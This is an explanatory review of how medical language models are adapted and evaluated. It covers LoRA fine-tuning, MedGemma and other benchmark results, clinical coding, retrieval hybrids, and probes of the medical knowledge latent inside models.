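The loss is 2.3 when the model gives the correct output a probability of 10%, and 0.7 when the probability is 50%. A few examples can have a large influence if training repeats them often enough. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on 193,000 exam questions and 64 examples of longer answers to patients' questions, but those 64 made up a quarter of the training mix.

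Reinforcement learning, which produced the AlphaMed model described earlier, works on medical questions as it does in general reasoning models. The training data needs only final answers that a program can check, not written explanations.

*MedS3* uses a related method that also scores intermediate steps. The model generates several final answers from each unfinished chain, and the share that are correct becomes the score for that step. In one example, the right answer was C and five attempts produced C, D, E, C and E, so the step scored 0.4. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the chains that ended correctly and trained a second model to predict the step scores. The second model then helps choose among several answers to each new question, so the system's best results combine fine-tuning with an inference-time method.

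### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W*, LoRA uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Training changes only *B* and *A*.

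Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as *W*.

A tiny example shows what LoRA gives up in return. Let *B* be the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (0.1, 0, −0.3). Their product is a 3 by 3 matrix:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
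| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trained numbers can change all nine numbers in a matrix, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. A higher rank allows more varied changes but takes more compute to train.

The trained *B* and *A* matrices form a small file called an adapter. Removing it restores the original model, so a hospital can keep one base model with separate adapters for coding and for sorting messages. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, because *BA* is a correction to that model's weights. A common variant, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights to save more memory.

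### The same model before and after medical training

The journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 study, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), added confidence intervals to the main results table but still has no scores for the untuned PaLM 2 for comparison.

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, which introduced Med-PaLM, compares the original PaLM with a fine-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, using few-shot prompts for both. Flan-PaLM scored higher on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA at every model size. On PubMedQA, the Flan-PaLM with 8 billion weights beat the PaLM of the same size by more than 30%. But Flan-PaLM was fine-tuned to follow instructions in general, not specifically for medicine, so fine-tuning can raise medical scores without teaching any medicine.

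*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) tests whether further medical training makes models more accurate. It extends the group's earlier comparison from seven medical models to ten and adds questions about real clinical notes. Developers had made these models by further training versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on medical text, question sets or both. The researchers chose the best prompt for each model separately and included three worked examples. The table counts a medical model as better or worse only where the difference was statistically significant.

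| Questions | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style, seven models | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| About clinical notes, ten models | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

On clinical notes, the medical models did worse than the models they were built from more than half the time. One possible reason is that much of the medical models' training text came from research papers, whereas clinical notes are full of jargon, abbreviations and grammatical errors.

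Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned the medical models, and the models they were built from, on each benchmark's training questions. Starting from a medical model added an average of 1.6 points on exam-style questions but no significant gain on clinical notes. A hospital with its own labelled notes would therefore have gained little by starting from one of these medical models.

These results are less favourable than many developers' own claims. The developers of three of the seven model families had not compared their medical models with the original models, and no developer had tested whether the gains were statistically significant. But all ten models are now old, and the test was multiple-choice, so it couldn't show whether medical training improved longer answers.

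MedGemma, a more recent medical model that Google built from its open Gemma 3 models, did better against its original. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. These results are for the smaller version, which has 4 billion weights.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gain in points | Training included questions from the same source |
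|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4% | 64.1% | 11.7 | Yes |
| MedMCQA | 45.7% | 55.7% | 10.0 | Yes |
| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 | Yes |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 11.6% | 14.2% | 2.6 | No |

The training data closely matched MedQA. It included the benchmark's training questions, with answers from a larger model, and about 200,000 synthetic questions that Google's Gemini wrote after seeing examples from the training set. The gain was much smaller, at 2.6 points, on MedXpertQA, whose questions were not used in training. MedXpertQA is also far harder, so the match between training and test may not be the only reason for the difference. The 2.6-point gain is probably not due to chance, since the test has 2,450 questions.

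In Sellergren and colleagues' results, the small MedGemma's score on the college biology part of MMLU fell from 77.8% to 70.8%, although they describe improvements on every benchmark. The drop is about ten of 144 questions, so it could be chance. The larger MedGemma scored 86.2% on MedQA, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3, but it used extra computation while answering, which may explain some of the gap.

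Physicians also rated the models' longer answers and marked 15.4% of the small MedGemma's responses as factually inaccurate, compared with 18.5% of Gemma 3's. This suggests the training did more than teach an exam format, although Google's own team ran the comparison.

### Medical models against newer general ones

Switching to a newer general model can add more accuracy than medical training does. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives MedQA scores of 69.1% for the updated 4B MedGemma and 76.8% for Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model from Alibaba. Gemma 3 4B, the general model MedGemma is built on, scored 52.4%, so medical training added 16.7 points, while switching to Qwen would have added 24.4. These gains are approximate because the scores come from two Google papers that may have used different prompts.

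General models also took the top places on LiveMedBench, the benchmark that regularly adds new cases. GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, while Baichuan M3, a medical model, scored 25.6%. But Baichuan M3 beat some general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and may have favoured those from other OpenAI models.

Yan and colleagues found that 35% to 48% of failures on LiveMedBench came from not adapting medical knowledge to each patient. For example, an answer might give the standard treatment but overlook a condition that rules it out. Training on more medical text may do little to reduce these errors.

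Small medical models can still perform well for their size. On *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. It was particularly good at classifying specific disorders. It trailed the leading general models on open-ended tasks, scoring 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequential questions, compared with about 96% for the leading models.

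In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma 27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the study, this doesn't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, architecture and amount of training.

### Clinical coding

Fine-tuning is more useful for a narrow task with its own rules, such as clinical coding. A coder reads a note and assigns codes from ICD-10-CM, a list of about 72,000 billable codes for diagnoses and other reasons for care. A small slip produces the wrong code. For example, I11.0 is hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, while I11.9 is the same disease without it.

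Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes, then split them into 67 for training, 20 for development and 120 for testing. They compared prompts on two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 3 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.5. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with only exact code matches counted as correct.

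| Prompt | Haiku 3 | Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 41.6 | 39.8 |
| Find key phrases, then code | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 27.0 | 47.4 |
| Detailed instructions | 36.0 | 47.9 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning | 27.2 | 55.6 |

Better prompts raised Sonnet's score by almost 16 points, but every longer prompt lowered Haiku's. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to follow and benefit from structured instructions. They then fine-tuned four versions of Haiku on the 67 training notes, varying only what the model had to write.

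| Required output | Haiku 3 before | Haiku 3 after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, then description | 40.6 | 56.9 |
| Description, then code | 30.4 | 52.0 |
| Description only | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Code only | 32.7 | 0.0 |

With the best format, fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by 16.3 points, to about that of the well-prompted stronger model. The difference between their scores, 56.9 and 55.6, is too small to matter on 120 notes. A hospital could reach about the same accuracy by writing a better prompt for the stronger model or by labelling notes to fine-tune the cheaper one.

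Training on the same notes reduced the score to zero when the model had to write only the codes. This suggests that training broke the output in some way, since a model that was just bad at coding would still get some common codes right. Writing the description as well may help by linking each code to words the model already knows. A team that tried just the code-only format would have concluded that fine-tuning was useless. A small development set is enough to catch a failure this large before anyone uses the model.

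Specialised training can also fit a model too closely to one setting. PLM-ICD, an earlier coding model that performed well on inpatient records, scored 24.8 on these outpatient notes, below the untuned Haiku. A hospital should therefore test a tuned coding model on notes from every department that will use it.

### Messages from patients

In *PVminerLLM* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model had to label messages and survey answers from patients, along with some replies from clinicians, for subjects such as emotional support, shared decisions and social problems. If a patient wrote that she missed an appointment because she had no transport, the model should identify the social problem and copy the words that mention it. There are eight main labels and 26 finer ones, and one message can need several.

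Fodeh and colleagues collected 1,137 messages from 571 patients and tested models ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They began with a plain prompt, then wrote a longer one that defined the labels, listed the valid combinations and told the model to check its work. The longer prompt helped, but the models still confused similar labels, missed rare ones and copied too much or too little of the message.

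Fodeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with QLoRA. The loss counted only the tokens in the answer, so training didn't teach the models to reproduce the instructions or the message. The best F1 scores were 83.8 for the main codes, 80.7 for the finer codes and 87.0 for the supporting words. They report that the tuned models substantially outperformed prompting, and that even small ones did well.

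Fine-tuning suits this task because the researchers defined the labels themselves. A general model may interpret a message correctly but still misplace the boundary between two labels. Hundreds of examples can show that boundary more precisely than a written definition. However, the training and test messages came from the same collection, so scores might be lower at a new clinic.

### Medical images

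Medical training made a larger difference on some images than on most text questions. The small MedGemma answered 69.8% of questions about tissue slides correctly, compared with 37.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 42.7% for the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On retinal photographs, MedGemma scored 64.9%, Gemma 14.4% and Gemini 27.7%. Gemini did better than MedGemma on skin conditions, scoring 81.0% to MedGemma's 71.8%.

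These test images came from the same sources as some of the training images, which probably helped MedGemma. But Sellergren and colleagues also fine-tuned both small models on three image datasets that MedGemma had not seen. MedGemma generally did better, especially when the models were fine-tuned on only 10% of the examples. In one test, Gemma 3 learned only to give the most common answer every time.

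Jeong and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no benefit from medical training in two older models that handle images. MedGemma's training was much larger. For example, about 32.5 million pairs of tissue images and captions were available for it. A team working with images should therefore try a current medical model as well as a general one before labelling its own data.

### Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model

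Fine-tuning and retrieval can be used together, but their gains are not always additive. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 104 text questions. It compared a plain prompt, ordinary retrieval and a multi-step system. The last two searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.

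The multi-step system works as follows:

1. Mistral Large, a general model, extracts the main concepts from the question.
2. A supervisor program assigns each answer option to a separate search.
3. Each search looks for evidence about its option and revises the query if necessary.
4. GPT-4o-mini summarises the evidence for and against each option.
5. The tested model reads the combined report and chooses an answer.

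The table shows the number of correct answers out of 104 for the four medically tuned models and the two Gemma 3 originals.

| Model | Medically tuned | Plain prompt | Ordinary retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 48 | 55 | 64 |
| MedGemma 4B | Yes | 58 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 68 | 69 | 79 |
| MedGemma 27B | Yes | 74 | 78 | 84 |
| Med42 8B | Yes | 70 | 70 | 78 |
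| Med42 70B | Yes | 75 | 78 | 82 |

The four tuned models averaged 67% with either the plain prompt or ordinary retrieval, and 75% with the multi-step system. Wind and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and retrieval have complementary strengths.

In both Gemma pairs, combining medical training with multi-step retrieval gained more than either method alone, but less than the sum of their separate gains. For the 4B model, training alone gained 10 correct answers and retrieval alone gained 16. Together they gained 21, so the two methods fixed some of the same errors. For the 27B model, the separate gains were 6 and 11, and the combined gain was 16, one less than their sum.

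There were too few questions for a gain from multi-step retrieval to be statistically significant in any one of the four tuned models, but the improvement across all 25 models was clear. Part of that improvement may come from the extra computation and from the two other models that prepared the report, rather than from the retrieved evidence. Having those two models do the same work without any search would separate these causes.

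### What the September 2026 review found

Patel and colleagues reviewed 35 studies. Seventeen used retrieval, seven used fine-tuning, and eleven used hybrid systems, most of which combined the two with structured prompts. Overall, the reviewers recommend fine-tuning for narrow classification, retrieval for questions that depend on guidelines, and a hybrid for complex tasks that combine several kinds of data.

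The best fine-tuning results were for predictions with a fixed set of outcomes. One model reached an area under the curve of 0.912 for detecting cancer, and another reached 0.892 for predicting major depression. The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A model with a high value can still give inaccurate risk estimates, such as estimates that are twice the true risk for every patient.

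Retrieval raised accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% on one guideline task. Hybrid systems for stroke triage, skin disease, imaging and cancer exceeded 90% accuracy on data from outside the development set.

The studies used different patients, models and measures, so these figures don't show which method would work best on a given task. Patel and colleagues judged the studies too varied to combine in a meta-analysis. They rated 25 of the 35 at high risk of bias, nine at unclear risk and one at low risk. Common problems were unrepresentative patients, too little testing on outside data, and no check of whether predicted risks matched actual ones. Twenty-two were computer benchmarks, and four were prospective, all early proof-of-concept trials. The advice on matching methods to tasks is sensible and agrees with the coding and message studies, but the review gives it only weak support.

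### Forgetting and false facts

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it did well before, which researchers call forgetting. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so a change that improves how the model assigns billing codes may also alter how it writes a letter or follows an instruction. The HIV study suggests forgetting as one reason some medical models did no better than general ones. Jiang and colleagues warn that training on very short answers, such as single letters or phrases, can reduce a model's general fluency.

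The usual way to protect a model's general abilities is to mix general data into the medical training. MedGemma's developers limited medical data to 2% when training the part of the model that processes images, and to about 12% in the next stage, which trained the language model to work with that part. MedGemma's scores on general tests fell only slightly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for one task can skip this mixing if it uses the model for nothing else. Otherwise, it should test the model on its other tasks before and after training.

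Using fine-tuning to teach new facts carries another risk. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its antibiotic protocols, which the model has never seen. Training rewards the model for stating exact doses that its weights don't yet encode. It may learn some of the doses, but it may also learn to give a confident dose whenever someone asks, including for drugs the protocols don't cover. A simple check is to ask the tuned model about invented protocols.

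Training doesn't always increase false statements, as the physicians' ratings of MedGemma show. The quality of the examples matters, and Jiang and colleagues point out that training text written by language models often contains hallucinations. Retrieval is the safer first choice for facts that change or must be exact, because staff can read and correct the source.

### Privacy, cost and upkeep

Fine-tuning can protect or threaten privacy, depending on where it happens. A small model can be tuned and run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records stay on site. Using a commercial tuning service usually means uploading labelled records to the provider. In either case, a model can memorise parts of its training text and sometimes repeat them. The hospital should therefore remove identifying details before training and protect the resulting weights or adapter as carefully as the records.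 Deleting a patient's record from a search index is simple, but removing its influence from trained weights generally requires retraining without it.

Labelling often costs more than computation. If each note took ten minutes to code, two experts would have needed a total of 69 hours to each code all 207 notes for Yuan and colleagues, before anyone resolved disagreements. Fine-tuning a small model with LoRA is cheap by comparison. Any savings come once the model is in use. Sellergren and colleagues put the computing cost of the most expensive model they tested at 500 times that of MedGemma 4B. For a hospital that processes thousands of notes a day, even a much smaller difference could cover the cost of labelling.

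After fine-tuning a model, the hospital has to maintain it. If the code list or labelling scheme changes, the hospital needs new examples and another round of training. Commercial providers also retire old models, and an adapter trained on the old one won't work on its replacement. With an open model, the hospital can keep using the same version, which also helps when it needs to document exactly which version it used. However, that version gradually falls behind newer models.

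The labelled examples stay useful for longer than the tuned model does. When a new general model appears, the hospital can first run it on the test set with a plain prompt. If the new model matches the tuned one at an acceptable price, the hospital doesn't need to train again. Otherwise, it can tune the new model on the same training examples.

### Which method to try first

The table starts from the error that appears in testing.

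| What goes wrong | Try first | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on many kinds of question | A stronger or newer general model with a plain prompt | A longer reasoning setting |
| It misunderstands the task, for example by flagging acceptable notes as errors | A clearer definition of the task | Automatic prompt optimisation |
| It knows a fact when asked directly but misses it in a full case | A reasoning model | Review by a model from another company |
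| Its answer varies between runs but is usually right | A vote over a few runs | A clinician's check of split votes |
| It lacks a local rule or gives outdated advice | Retrieval, or the whole guideline in the prompt | Repairs to the search, guided by its log |
| It answers wrongly with the right passage in the prompt | Removing irrelevant passages | A stronger model |
| It confuses a hospital's own labels or breaks a required format | Written definitions and a few examples, on a strong model | Fine-tuning with LoRA on checked examples |
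| A large model does the task well but costs too much or can't run locally | A current small model with the same prompt | Fine-tuning the small model on that task |
| It misreads a specialised type of medical image | A model already trained on that type of image | Fine-tuning that model on local images |

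## What the gains show about medical knowledge already in the model

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if a better prompt raises its medical score without adding medical facts, the extra correct answers must come from something already in the weights. This is the argument for latent knowledge, which is knowledge stored in a model that doesn't appear in its ordinary answers. If a model already contains much of the knowledge a hospital needs, the hospital should try elicitation (getting the model to use that knowledge) before retrieval or medical training.

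A gain from prompting is evidence of medical knowledge already in the model only if the prompt adds no medical facts, and many prompts do add some. Even a prompt that adds none may raise accuracy by helping the model reason better, handle exam questions more skilfully, or reproduce an answer from its training data.

### What each method adds to the prompt

An instruction to think step by step is the clearest test of what a model already knows, because it adds no medical content. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of longer medical reasoning, reports that such an instruction raised the MedQA score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, from 61.5% to 64.5%. The 32-billion-weight version was essentially unchanged, going from 75.3% to 74.9%. Where the instruction does help, the model may have derived the answer instead of recalling it. For example, a model might recall that the kidneys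 clear a certain drug, read that the patient's kidneys are failing, and conclude that the dose should be lower. The gain would then show that the weights contained the fact about the drug, but not that they contained the conclusion about the dose.

Voting across repeated runs adds no information, so if it improves accuracy, the model was already giving the right answer more often than any other on some questions that a single run could miss.

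Exemplars carry medical facts. A solved gonorrhoea question that mentions which organisms a routine culture misses could help with the chlamydia case. Medprompt's exemplars combine reasoning from GPT-4's own weights with questions and an answer key from the benchmark. Optimised prompts can also contain facts, as the ones for finding errors in clinical notes did. Retrieved passages add the most information, so gains from retrieval are the weakest evidence about what the model already contained.

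On a four-option exam, the prompt always includes the right answer. The options are easy to overlook as a source of information because every method gets them.

### Estimating the hidden part

One way to estimate hidden knowledge is to ask each question several times and compare three scores: the accuracy of a single answer, the accuracy of the majority answer, and the share of questions that at least one run gets right. The last score, called best-of-many, needs an adjustment for guessing.

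Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions ten times each. Its first answers score 80%, a majority vote scores 84%, and at least one of the ten runs is right on 93% of the questions. The 13-point gap between 80% and 93% does not by itself show hidden knowledge, because a program that picked options at random would be right at least once in ten tries on about 94% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

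A more informative approach is to count how often the other nine runs were right on the 200 questions that the model first got wrong. The table compares invented results with what two kinds of guessing would produce on all 200.

| Right answers in the other nine runs | Observed | Guessing among four options | Guessing between two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 130 questions | 185 | 200 |
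| At least six | 50 questions | 2 | 51 |

Guessing among all four options would explain only about two of the 50 questions in the bottom row. On the other 48, or 4.8% of the exam, the model usually produces the right answer but happened to miss it the first time.

The estimate falls if the model can rule out two options and then guesses between the others. It can't have done this on all 200 questions, because the right answer would then have turned up at least once on nearly all of them. But it could have done so on 130, which would account for about 33 of the 50 and leave 17. The hidden part is therefore between 1.7% and 4.8% of the exam, well below the 13 points suggested by best-of-many. The lower figure leaves out the partial medical knowledge needed to rule out two options.

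*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on each of 10,178 MedQA questions. About a third of its answers were wrong, and 31% of those wrong answers were to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten runs. Random guessing would get at least six right on only 2% of questions, so luck explains little of this. A majority vote over the ten runs raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the test set. For Qwen2.5-7B, 15.8% of wrong answers were to questions that it got right in at least six runs.

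Both are small, older models. The stronger o1-preview gained only 1.1 points on MedQA from 15 votes, so it had much less of this kind of hidden knowledge to recover.

Questions without answer options make guessing harder but don't eliminate it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 non-medical questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle, to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On average, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 sampled answers was right 22.0% of the time. At least one of the 1,000 was right for 44.3% of the questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the increase to 44.3% is due to guessing, and someone without the answer key couldn't pick out the right answer from the thousand.

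### What the answer options contribute

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 exam questions and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade twelve models' free-text answers. The models' average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. An independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 grading decisions, so grading errors probably didn't cause the drop.

If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, a score of 82.3% means it knows (82.3 − 25)/75 = 76.4% of the answers, so blind guessing would explain only about 6 of the 31 points. Much of the rest probably comes from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones. Some questions also make little sense without their options. The leukaemia question, for instance, asks which of four listed factors matters most.

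The two medically trained models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most: 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But on MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the later US licensing exams, two general models lost more than either MedGemma, so this pattern may depend on the questions.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a different test. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In one question, for example, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the 100 questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68 with step-by-step reasoning.

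| Model | Original question | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle three models share a row because the article's text and table disagree about which of them had which drop.

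Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through a case would do equally well on both versions, so they take the drops as a sign of pattern matching. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, held up best, which fits this reading. But the altered question is also harder, because the model has to be confident enough to reject three plausible treatments instead of just picking the best of four options. Models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom right in exams. Adding that option to questions where it is wrong would help measure this tendency, and testing doctors on the same 68 questions would show how much harder the altered version is for people.

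Both experiments suggest that multiple-choice scores overstate what a model can produce on its own, but they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge. A model that recognises the right drug in a list has encoded some link between the drug and the disease, even if it can't name the drug when asked.

### Exam skill and memorised questions

Medprompt raised GPT-4's scores about as much on exams outside medicine as on medical ones, so skill at taking exams probably explains some of its gains. Latent knowledge could still contribute, because GPT-4 could also have had unused knowledge of law and accounting that the same prompt helped it use. But the result makes it hard to claim that Medprompt works by drawing out medical knowledge in particular.

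Memorised exam questions are a more serious problem for the argument. A model that saw a question and its answer during training may choose the right letter without being able to apply the underlying fact to a patient. The prompt would still have elicited something stored in the weights, but a memorised answer would be of no use in a clinic.

Nananukul and Kejriwal found that models did better on questions they could reconstruct from the options alone, and that this advantage roughly doubled, to 14.5 points, when the models had to answer without the options. Memorisation would produce this pattern, since a remembered answer helps most when there is no list to choose from. But easier questions might produce a similar pattern, because they may also be easier to reconstruct.

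Two other results suggest that memorisation isn't the main source of the scores. Models both reconstructed and correctly answered between 6.9% and 25.2% of the questions. Familiar questions also didn't explain why larger models scored higher. When only the larger of two models from one company answered a question correctly, it could reconstruct the question less often than usual, by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Reconstruction is an imperfect test, so these results don't rule out a role for memorisation.

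### Recall and reasoning

The remaining possibilities are that better methods help a model recall medical facts or reason with them. Some researchers have tried to separate the two by sorting exam questions. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) defines recall as retrieving and applying general medical knowledge, and clinical reasoning as combining information about one patient under uncertainty. It counts the first step of the US licensing exam as recall, and the second and third steps as reasoning.

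Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, trained a small model on expert labels to classify the questions in 11 benchmarks as mainly recall or mainly reasoning. Only 32.8% were mainly reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, scored 56.9% on the recall questions and 44.8% on the reasoning questions, and the other models they tested also did worse on reasoning.

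These labels are rough. The classifier matched the expert labels 81% of the time, while a program that used only question length reached 72%. Reasoning questions tend to be long case histories, so the lower scores could partly come from the extra reading. Reasoning questions also require facts, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the error was in the facts or the reasoning.

Thapa and colleagues also started the model's reply with a wrong answer and a remark that it might be mistaken, then let the model continue. MedReason, another medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Its weights were the same in both runs, so whatever had produced the right answers was still there. This is good evidence that the context can stop a model from using what it has, which makes it more believable that a better context can help.

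Recall may depend on reasoning. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked four questions about the fact without the article. Two of these were reversed, so "Where did Oasis play their first show?" became a question about which band played its first show at that venue. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly in most attempts.

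By this measure, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the reasoning-trained models had missed, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Each question needed just one fact, so there was little to work out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models find what they have stored.

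If medicine works the same way, some of the gain from chain of thought comes from better recall. The gain might be largest for questions about rare diseases. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read Wikipedia articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from little-read articles, compared with 84.6% of those from popular ones. However, Wikipedia is probably in every model's training data, while many clinical details are not.

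### When longer reasoning stops helping

Huang and colleagues looked for the point where medical models run out of knowledge to use. They had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning for difficult exam questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on it. They then varied the models' reasoning limit from 128 to 8,192 tokens.

Accuracy rose with longer reasoning but levelled off at about 4,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues also forced the model to continue by replacing its end-of-reasoning signal with the word "Wait". This works well in mathematics, where a model can often find its own mistakes, but it added little in medicine and sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

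One explanation for the errors is missing or wrong medical knowledge. In one example, the smallest model reasoned the longest but never stated that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, comes from the internal carotid artery. Both a version trained on more examples and a larger model stated this fact and answered correctly after fairly short reasoning.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | MedQA | Average over ten tests |
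|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 61.5% | 51.3% |
| m1-7B | 1,000 | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| m1-7B | About 23,000 | 75.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| m1-32B | 1,000 | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The first thousand examples raised the 7B model's MedQA score by 9.5 points. A thousand exam questions can cover only a small part of medicine, so most of that gain probably came from teaching the model to use knowledge it already had. Another 22,000 examples added 4.8 points and could have taught it more facts. With the same thousand examples, the 32B model scored 12.5 points more than the 7B model. A larger model may store more medical knowledge, but it may also reason better, so these scores alone don't prove that knowledge limits the smaller model's accuracy.

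The direct evidence is a handful of failed answers that Huang and colleagues chose to show. Liu sorted many more wrong answers and found a different pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, 21.5% of wrong answers contained a factual error, while 34.5% had correct facts but faulty logic. Another 31% were on questions the model usually got right, and 13% were unclear. But a language model did most of the sorting between factual and logical errors, and even two clinical students often disagreed about which was which.

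A better test would be to state the missing fact in the prompt and see whether m1-7B then answers correctly. Until someone does this for a large set of questions, missing knowledge is a plausible but unproven limit for small models. Calderon and colleagues' results support the idea that smaller models store fewer facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion, both far higher than the rates for the largest models.

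### Reading answers from inside the model

Asking a model questions can reveal only the knowledge that reaches its output. Researchers can look for more in its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. If the probe is more accurate than anything the model writes, the model has encoded knowledge that is missing from its output.

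Gekhman and colleagues built a careful version of this test. For each question, they collected right and wrong candidate answers and counted the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. It had two right and four wrong candidates, which made eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, because the model gave BMW a high probability. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

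On average over the three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best method based on the model's output. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, so no vote over those attempts could recover it.

The medical results are less striking. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights, using 500 MedQA questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer. The probes beat two measures of how uncertain the model's output was, but did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes". So the probes found medical knowledge that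 the models didn't always use when answering, but a simple follow-up question could also reveal it.

The probes' performance also depended on the source of the questions. Their area under the curve fell by only about 0.03 on new medical specialties and by 0.10 when the wording changed from textbook prose to clinical notes or everyday language. It fell by 0.12 on the medical parts of MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a probe partly learns the structure of a dataset instead of medical truth.

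Liu also tried to use the hidden states to correct answers. A probe could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B's answer was right, with an area under the curve of 0.72 on held-out questions and 0.61 on a separate test set. Liu then shifted the hidden states in the direction associated with right answers while the model was working, but none of 29 variations on this method improved accuracy. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model uses it to work out its answers. Liu also cites a study of clinical triage by Basu and colleagues, in which hidden states distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, but four ways of intervening on them did not improve decisions.

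A probe that detects a wrong answer doesn't show that the model contains the right one. The probe may only be detecting uncertainty, which is why Gekhman and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question. For now, probes are more useful for deciding which answers a doctor should check than for improving them. All these medical tests used small models, so they can't show how much knowledge the strongest models have that doesn't appear in their answers.

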